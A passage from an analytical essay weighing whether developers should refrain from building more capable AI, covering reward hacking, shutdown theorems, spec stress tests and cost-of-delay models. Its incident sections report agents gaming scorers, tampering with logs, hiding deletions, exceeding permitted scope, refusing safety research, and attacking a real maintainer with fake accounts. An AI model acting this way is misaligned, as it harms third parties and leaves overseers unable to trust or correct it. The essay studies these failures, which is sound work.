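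Language models choose their words by probability, so the negative part of this result applies to them. But the standard is extremely strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of behaviours, including a pair where training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser test, under which a proxy fails only if optimising it leaves the system doing worse than some reference behaviour. Some imperfect proxies provably pass that test.

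### Contracts with gaps

Economists have long studied a version of this problem. A complete contract would state what an employee or contractor must do in every possible situation, and real contracts almost never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the objectives developers give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way. Incomplete contracts between people still work because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. A removal man paid by the box won't smash a vase in his way, although his contract doesn't mention vases. The paper proposes building AI that can fill gaps in its objectives in the same way.

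In 2018, a robot trained only with a reward learned nothing about vases, whereas models trained on human text learn a great deal about them. The forum post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can now convey both their meaning and their actual preferences to a computer, so most older writing about alignment rests on an outdated assumption. This is a good point about the statement gap, but it applies much less to the training gap, because a contractor can understand a custom and still ignore it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though their training data presumably included plenty of text about computer crime.

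The comparison also weakens one common argument for P2. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, observe that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so developers can't reach full alignment. Employers can't list everything an employee might do either. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, suggests asking instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs. That question is closer to what P2 needs, because an adequate specification only has to cover the situations that matter.

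### Values that don't fit one scale

Some critics think that human values resist specification altogether. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, drew on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Imagine three worlds:

- In world A, a million people have excellent lives, at level 100.
- In world B, the same million are at 101, and another 99 million people have lives barely worth living, at level 1.
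- In world C, all 100 million people are at level 3.

B seems better than A, since everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people are glad to be alive. C seems better than B, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. But many people are sure that A is better than C. No objective function can match all three judgements, because it would have to give A a higher number than C, C a higher number than B, and B a higher number than A.

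Philosophers have proved stricter versions of earlier impossibility theorems, using weaker assumptions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes one showing that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions that each look reasonable. Eckersley concluded that powerful AI should not have a fixed utility function and should always stay somewhat uncertain about its objective.

The theorems apply only to something that ranks every possible population. A language model has no such ranking written into it, and an assistant that helps with tax returns doesn't need one. The theorems also apply to people. Governments make decisions that affect how many people will be born, and few people think they must stop making those decisions until philosophers resolve the paradox.

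Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader philosophical case with three premises. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, so data about preferences can't determine the right values. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no formula can represent them fully. And AI systems change the world in ways that old definitions don't fit. For example, developers might train a model to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later learns to give clear explanations that don't match its actual reasoning, "transparent" could mean either clear or accurate, and the original specification can't distinguish the two.

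Spizzirri thinks that the usual remedies undermine each other. Collecting more data about preferences doesn't help if the preferences conflict, and balancing several objectives doesn't help if their meanings keep changing. But he is arguing against *closed* specification, which nobody revises as the world changes. He accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every closed approach must fail. Companies only partly fit his description because they revise their documents and retrain their models, though each released version stays fixed until they replace it. His point about plural values also proves less than it seems to, because people can know that an AI system shouldn't start a pandemic without knowing exactly how to weigh liberty against equality.

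### The cost of agreeing on everything

Even if people knew exactly what they valued, they would still have to convey it. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models this as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they very probably agree, within a small margin, on every task. They can always reach agreement, but the number of messages may grow exponentially. When the number of distinct tasks is exponential, the paper's lower bound shows that no method of communication can avoid this growth.

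Specifying an AI system's behaviour separately for every possible situation quickly becomes infeasible. If each situation is described by 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible situations. With 300 such facts, there are more possible situations than atoms in the observable universe.

Training on human text gives people and AI models a lot of common ground, but reaching agreement can still take a lot of communication, even between agents that start with identical beliefs. AI models handle most new cases by extrapolating from old ones without asking anybody. That is useful, but it isn't the high-confidence agreement that Nayebi's model requires. The more promising approach is to agree on less, perhaps only on a short list of things a system must never do and a rule that it must let people correct it.

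### Machines that ask first

Some researchers hoped to derive the principle "let people correct you" from mathematics alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

Suppose an AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise nothing happens. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so an assistant that maximises value to Alice will ask. In general, such an assistant never loses by deferring if the person always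 chooses correctly.

People sometimes choose wrongly or lie, and machines sometimes mishear them. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) analyses a more confident assistant, with values from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. For the less confident assistant, the threshold is about 31%.

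So the off-switch game's guarantee depends on the machine's starting beliefs. A machine with strange beliefs might be almost certain that people would welcome a disastrous plan, and conclude that an objection was probably a mistake. The game was meant to spare developers from specifying the right objective, but they still have to give the machine the right initial uncertainty about what people want.

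*The shutdown problem* (2024) gives another reason for caution. It proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. The theorems are meant to guide the search for a solution, and they do not rule out designs that violate one of the conditions.

It is unclear whether either set of results applies to language models. As Neth notes, nothing in the transformer, the design behind current models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. Developers can train a model to follow a written rule about accepting shutdown, but whether it obeys then depends on how well the training worked, and the theorem provides no guarantee.

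### Optimising less

Most of the bad results depend on strong optimisation, so an obvious response is to optimise less. Developers often do this already when they train a model on human preferences, by penalising it for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In the standard formula, which appears in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the new probability of an answer is proportional to

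old probability × e^(reward/λ)

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to where it began.

Suppose a model can give a sound answer or a flattering one, and starts out flattering 10% of the time. The reward is slightly wrong, giving 0.4 to the sound answer and 0.6 to the flattering one. If λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is 1, the model flatters 12% of the time after training. If λ is 0.05, it flatters 86% of the time. The harm done by the same flawed reward therefore depends heavily on λ.

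A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, applies a stricter version of this idea. It ranks the actions that a safe starting system might take and picks at random from, say, the best 1%, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. If the starting system would do something terrible once in a million times, the quantilizer would do it at most once in 10,000. Cross et al. and Skalse et al. both mention quantilizers as a promising alternative to maximising a reward.

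Quantilization suits models trained on human text, because imitating people is a fairly safe starting point. But its safety guarantee weakens as developers demand better results. To get results that the starting system would reach once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer would have to choose from roughly the best billionth of that system's actions, and the guarantee would become almost worthless. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build systems far more capable than people, and perhaps the best theoretical support for P2.

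Developers could also change the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if people keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, a robot can make steady improvements. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their updates. Neth adds that people would have to measure the things they left out because they were hard to measure. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. But someone still has to notice in time, and the system has to let them stop it. Both approaches therefore need reliable correction, which is already part of the revised P1.

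### From theorem to duty

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) comes closest to deriving a policy from these results. It argues that a model almost never satisfies its objective exactly, even if the objective is perfect, because its size, data and training time are limited. Developers also can't state their intentions perfectly. Under strong optimisation, both kinds of error can lead to Goodhart failures, in which pushing a measure higher makes the real outcome worse. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance where these failures will begin and a capable system might resist correction.

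It is hard to dispute that both gaps exist. The argument is weaker where it moves from "nobody has shown that these errors are harmless" to treating disaster as the default under strong optimisation, because an error that nobody has classified might be harmless. There may be good reasons to make developers prove that it is, but those are ethical reasons about who should bear the burden of proof. The conclusion is also only that optimisation should be limited, which is milder than a ban on more capable systems. The argument implies that nobody knows exactly where to set that limit.

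The theorems make P2 more plausible as capability grows. The school's instruction was good enough for a weak optimiser, but the same instruction was bad for a strong one, so a specification that works for today's model may be inadequate for its successor. But the results don't show that this will happen at the next increase in capability, and today's recommendation systems already pursue incomplete objectives without destroying everything their designers left out.

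Even a full proof of P2 would not establish a duty to refrain, because it would not show that imposing the risk is wrong (P1) or that refraining would not be a worse wrong (P3). Spizzirri's first premise also applies here, so facts about what objectives do can't settle what developers ought to do.

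## How well current models follow written specifications: tests and incidents

Researchers have to observe how often a particular model breaks its developer's rules, because they can't work it out from theorems. They can test models in situations that tempt or confuse them and record the failures. They can also investigate incidents in which a system harmed, or nearly harmed, people and companies. Tests give failure rates, but only for situations that somebody thought of testing. Incidents show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but they give no rate, because nobody counts the occasions when a model could have misbehaved and didn't.

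### Where the documents run out

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for statement gaps by making models choose between conflicting values. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. A model that complies may help the company make a bad decision. The researchers also generated versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the values. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests, and selected about 300,000 that differed enough from each other to be worth comparing.

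Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another AI model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests. The answers diverged substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests.

These differences between the four companies' models are less worrying than they sound, because the companies want different things from their models and two good answers to the same request can differ. Testing whether models that share a specification all comply with it is more revealing, so Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges compare the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Model Spec. On a random sample of the requests, all five models passed 76% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed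 strongly with each other, those figures were 18% and 5.1%.

If five models give very different answers and every answer breaks the rules, the rules are probably at fault. Some rules in the Model Spec did contradict each other. Models had to assume the best of users, but also avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could have come from either a researcher or a criminal, a model might break one rule by answering and the other by refusing.

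Other conflicts were easier to miss because all the models handled them the same way. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Many people would approve of that refusal, but the document told models to present views from anywhere on the range of opinion. In a similar example, it told them to write a tobacco company's business plan without raising moral concerns.

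The judges also had trouble with the document. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and the three together scored 0.42 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out well-established science. The Model Spec required factual accuracy but didn't specify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

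Disagreement between judges also matters for training. If AI graders interpret an unclear rule differently, they will reward different behaviour in similar cases, and the model may never learn a consistent version of the rule.

A clear rule can also have the wrong effect. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined a Model Spec rule about preventing imminent harm, which told models to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. When models responded to an emergency with CPR instructions, AI judges marked them down for breaking the rule. Training a model on those judgements would teach it to withhold CPR instructions from someone whose father had just collapsed.

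These are real faults, but they don't show that written specifications are hopeless. Zhang and colleagues set out to make every request awkward, and the five OpenAI models still rarely all failed at once. Many of the conflicts concern tone, tact or office politics, which hardly matter for P2. The study is weakest on the dangers that do matter, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write about biological and chemical ones, so the collection contains too few of them. While the study is good evidence that a 2025 document gave unclear guidance about vaccine essays, it is much weaker evidence about whether such a document can prevent a catastrophe.

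### Rules that models have and still break

*SpecEval* mainly tested the training gap. Ahmed and colleagues checked whether a company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by the company's own model, which seems a minimal standard. They asked the models 20 questions per rule. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

The researchers chose questions that would draw a mixture of good and bad answers, so the results don't mean that OpenAI's models broke the rules in a quarter of ordinary conversations. The Google rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, so the low score is weak evidence about how well Google's current models do what Google wants.

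In these results, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's document more often overall than OpenAI's own models did. OpenAI's models did better on the style of refusals, which OpenAI wanted to be short and free of preaching. They mostly managed this, while Anthropic's models wrote long refusals with commentary. Perhaps most good behaviour comes from general training in being helpful and decent, and the particular document only adds the developer's preferred style. If so, faults in the wording matter less than they seem to, but developers also have less control over behaviour than a long, detailed document suggests.

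Agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, can do more damage than a chatbot that preaches. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published test results for 20 models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

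The table combines Gray Swan's own figure for Gemini 4 Neon with the rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

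The worst model cheated about 80 times as often as the best, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of current training methods. At least on tasks like these, some developers have come much closer than others to getting the behaviour they want, a difference obscured by the general term "developers" in P2.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as writing that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents meet such temptations many times a day. If each temptation carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 temptations. At 4.1%, the chance would exceed 50% after 17. These estimates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, since Gray Swan chose its scenarios for their temptations, but a company that runs thousands of agents should expect some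 cheating even from the best model.

Models did worse on harder tasks with explicit prohibitions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, counted an agent as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a hacking exercise or did something the rules expressly forbade. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the July 2026 tests cheated, and that when testers asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

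According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Clearer rules would not have helped much, because neither model had simply overlooked the existing ones.

### Three sets of incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a test much like AISI's. OpenAI was running agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research later investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings by one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200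 of these agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs during that time.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. The damage was limited. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and service credentials.

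OpenAI did not want this from its models, but the agents were trying to raise a score, and they pursued it at the expense of everything it left out, much as the school's AI system did with exam results. Their training in good conduct had some effect, as one agent decided that the plan was malicious and refused to take part. But with 1,200 agents at work, a good disposition that prevails only some of the time won't prevent an attack, because the agents that refuse can't stop the rest.

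The evidence is limited because the investigators had six days on site and OpenAI defined the period that counted as the incident. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading their records.

Later in July, AISI had an incident in its own laboratory. It had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. To measure the most the model could do, AISI left the model's internet access on and switched off the safety filters that Anthropic puts around its general-release models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes what followed. When the intended approach failed, the model mistook a real open-source software project for part of the exercise and submitted harmful code to it. The maintainer rejected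 the code. The model then created fake accounts to pose as several people and pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused again, and the model ran out of time.

This was one of several cases. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and Infobae reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs (about one in five). The incident is unusually informative because AISI also knew how many runs had gone well.

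Anthropic had meanwhile been checking its own tests, and in July it disclosed three incidents involving three different Claude models, the earliest from April. These models, too, ran without the usual external filters, but they had received their normal safety training. In the most serious case, Kumari reports, Mythos 5 put a harmful package into a public software library and got into a real security company's database.

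Some of the blame belongs to people. Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, and a configuration mistake made this false. Causing harm in what one has been told is a simulation is different from causing it knowingly. But Claude kept reasoning as if it were in a simulation after seeing good evidence that it wasn't, and Anthropic's September assessment criticised its biased reasoning and recklessness.

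### Knowing that an act is harmful

After an incident, researchers can return a model to the moment before it went wrong, change one detail and rerun it many times, which turns a single event into something close to an experiment. Anthropic and AISI both did this with the attack on the software project and published their findings on 23 October 2026.

Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models tested under similar conditions. Anthropic then edited Mythos 5's progress notes to add a warning that its actions could hurt real people. When the warning came before the attack, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack had begun, however, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and clear evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5%, according to Infobae. Anthropic calls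 the effect momentum. After several steps, the model's own progress notes made the plan look already approved.

AISI found that warnings had less effect. It told the model repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, but the model attacked in almost every run. When AISI asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often answered that it would and then went ahead. In its reasoning, the model often described real targets as simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. AISI's results may differ from Anthropic's because of when and where the warnings appeared. Anthropic put its most effective warning in the model's own notes before the attack started.

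The replays make a statement gap an unlikely explanation. The model applied the relevant principle correctly when asked about it, but failed to act on it while carrying out a task. Similarly, many drivers who would pass a written test on speed limits still break them.

Two things follow for the argument for refraining. First, a developer can't show that a model follows a rule by asking it whether an act would break the rule, because that tests understanding, and the failures had other causes. Second, telling an agent mid-task that it is hurting someone is a poor way to stop it, since the message failed at least 95% of the time in Anthropic's replays. The time limit and the maintainer's refusal worked much better, and neither depended on the model's cooperation.

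### Whether the gaps are shrinking

Some failures have become rarer. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models for signs that they would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed case, but it did find frequent refusals to help with the research. In Gray Swan's results, Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash models are Google's lighter ones, so size may explain part of the difference.

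Other failures have become more common. In September 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Pachocki called this model significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Both claims could be true. A model can behave better on average and still commit one serious kind of misconduct more often, perhaps because it is now skilled enough to carry it out.

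This makes trends hard to interpret. A model that can't break into a company's systems will never do so without permission, so part of weaker models' good record may reflect inability rather than obedience. Developers find out which it was when a more capable model is built. Anthropic's recent case studies offer a similar lesson. Its researchers were documenting agents that altered records or hid a code change while the blackmail results were improving.

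Harm can grow even as the rate of cheating falls. Suppose a model cheats on 4% of 1,000 tasks, or 40 times. If its successor cheats on only 0.8% of 100,000 tasks, it will cheat 800 times, and each case may be more serious because the successor has access to more. The Decoder reports that AISI, discussing its own cheating results, warned that the consequences could get worse even if the rate stayed the same, because more capable models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

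Developers are getting better at removing the failures they know about, but it is much less clear whether they are improving faster than the stakes are rising. P2 depends on that comparison.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these rates may be misleading, because a model might behave well only when it notices that it is being watched. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published alongside the model. In an update six days later, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider its results together with its findings on whether the model recognises evaluations. OpenAI also looks for cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward its work.

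A perfect score may therefore mean that the model follows its specification or only that it recognised the test, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between them. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models don't train on them, but a model can still notice that a situation looks contrived. More capable models will probably be better at noticing, so a perfect score may deserve less trust each year.

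But recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked a real project partly because it thought the project was simulated. Attacking a simulated project would have hurt nobody, and the exercise was about hacking. Some of the misconduct in hacking tests may therefore be weak evidence of how the same models would treat a customer's files. The drop from 83% to 13% after Anthropic's early warning supports this more charitable reading.

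It can't be the full explanation, because AISI repeatedly told the model the truth and the attacks continued. The charitable reading is also only partly reassuring, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is in the real world has to be right about when it is. During these incidents the model was wrong, and it kept the mistaken belief that let it finish the task.

Test results can therefore be biased in either direction. A model may look better than it is if it treats a scenario as a possible test of its honesty, or worse if it treats the scenario as a possible harmless exercise. Replays of real incidents are probably the best remedy available, because they begin from events that nobody staged to test the model's honesty. But few replays exist, and they cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

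### Imperfect reliability and P2

The models in these incidents could identify the harm, and some agents acted on that knowledge while others didn't. None of the incidents happened because a developer had failed to tell its models not to attack strangers. This is evidence against the strong claim that developers can't say what they want at all. They can say most of it in ordinary language, and the models understand it fairly well, with gaps and contradictions mainly where reasonable people would also disagree.

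Developers can't yet show that a model will act on what it understands, especially during long tasks, under pressure to reach a score, and in situations unlike those in training. This inability is enough for P2 where one lapse in a hundred could cause a pandemic, but not where a lapse would only spoil a spreadsheet that the owner can check.

Under the revised P1, a developer may also rely on people to catch and correct failures in time. Current models have met that standard so far, since the maintainer rejected the code and nothing that happened at Hugging Face was beyond repair. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have flagged the conduct seen in AISI's test, so the public was using a safer system than the one AISI tested.

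However, these incidents were discovered late. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the trouble started. On 23 July, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own incidents, about three months after the first one. The months of delay mattered little because the models had done little harm. If a system could do something irreversible, the same delay could mean that the problem was found too late for anyone to correct it.

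Observation thus supports P2 for systems that could do irreparable damage before anyone has read the logs. It supports P2 much less for modestly improved versions of today's models, whose worst known failures people have been able to contain. The developer would have to know in advance which kind of system it was about to build, and GPT-6 Astra's results in AISI's simulations suggest that a new model can behave better in most respects but be more dangerous in an important one.

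## What would be lost by waiting

P3 holds that refraining from building more capable AI is not itself a worse wrong. Whether that is true depends on the dangers of refraining. Critics of the argument for refraining say that people would go without the benefits of more capable AI, above all in medicine, and that researchers would miss what they can learn only by building it.

### The price of a year

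About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is roughly 60 million a year. If a more capable AI system would end these deaths but might also kill all eight billion people alive, 60 million people would die during each year of delay. Since 60 million is 0.75% of eight billion, a year's delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

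No technology will end all deaths, and the other assumptions are also open to question. Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change to the assumptions | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent only a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| Launching has a 20% chance of causing extinction, so the benefits arrive only 80% of the time | 0.6 points |
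| Each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| The year of waiting carries a 0.25% risk of some other extinction that AI would have prevented | 1 point |
| Humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, with 100 million births a year, and those people count | 0.06 points |

The row about years gained matters because most people who die in any given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill every child. If AI stopped ageing altogether, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and the answer would return to 0.75 points. A slow roll-out makes less difference than one might expect, because even if the cures took twenty years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push the whole process back by a year.

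Whether a year of waiting can achieve such a cut depends mostly on how large the risk is at the start. If the risk is 50% and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by five points, which easily justifies the delay. If the risk is 5%, the same research lowers it by only half a point, which is not quite enough. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that pausing could be right even at 5%, although its author puts the risk at 70%. This is plausible, since at 5% a year's pause would have to remove only about 15% of the risk. But if the risk is already below 0.75%, even research that eliminated it could not make up for the delay, counting only the lives of people alive today.

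### Counting future people

The estimated loss from waiting changes most when future people count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered an extreme case. Our local supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second's delay in settling them would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives. This seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

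Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because delay loses a tiny part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of anything else that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. Bostrom argued that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If a good future would last a billion years, for example, making it one percentage point more likely is worth ten million years of it. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

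This argument very strongly supports refraining, but it justifies too much. Taken literally, it would justify letting people die of curable diseases for a thousand centuries to cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. It also gives people who may never exist the same claim as people who do, which many philosophers reject. A more modest concern for future generations still makes a large difference. If we count only another thousand years of ordinary births, waiting is justified if it cuts the risk by 0.06 percentage points.

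### Counting only people alive now

In 2026 Bostrom asked what follows if only the interests of existing people matter. He thinks that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as

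(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

One model compares launching now with never launching. A second lets people wait while research reduces the risk. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launching is about eight months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. If the risk halves each year, the best waits are 2.6 and 3.9 years respectively. Very slow progress favours an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

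Other models assume that researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. Under that assumption, the best policy is often to hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years before deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The eight-month answer depends on a death rate that is too high for short delays. Because people have 40 years left on average, Bostrom assumes everyone has a 1-in-40 chance (2.5%) of dying each year. But the actual rate is only 0.75% (60 million deaths among eight billion people), since most people's deaths are decades away. With that rate and a starting risk of 20%, the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years, until the risk falls to about 6%. Because people alive now will die at a faster rate as they age, the right wait on his assumptions is somewhat shorter, but still years long.

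The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, as Bostrom does in several of his tables, the limit drops to about 44%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model maximises something most people don't want. He expects that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Many people also care about generations after their own, and the model leaves this out. Bostrom considers love for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandchildren give people a reason to wait and ailing grandparents give them a reason to hurry.

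A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests applying the same reasoning to earlier generations. If people in the year 1500 had had an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone, it would have been worth 70 expected years to each of them. They could otherwise hope for only 40, so according to the simple model they should have drunk it. If they had, probably no one born since would have existed. Bostrom says that his calculations don't imply any policy by themselves, and this example supports that caveat.

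### Wealth and longer lives

Many of the promised benefits of AI are economic. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction they could justify. He assumed that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, so continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption (10% ÷ 1%).

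How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. In these two cases, *c* is consumption relative to today's:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times yearly consumption. This reaches ten when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33%.
- If every doubling adds half as much as the one before, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times yearly consumption. This reaches ten when people are 57% richer, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4%.

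If the yearly risk is 2%, people should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five times yearly consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should not use the AI at all.

In a second model, Jones assumed that the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
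|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds about the same) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (each doubling adds half as much) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Life today is worth 6 on that scale and life with infinite wealth is worth 7, so a gamble on infinite wealth breaks even at a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

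Longer life doesn't lose value in this way. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in the middle row rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones considers the top row unappealing because it implies that almost any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. If he is right, cheaper goods and higher incomes are a weak reason to risk extinction, and the argument that waiting would lose too many benefits depends almost entirely on medicine.

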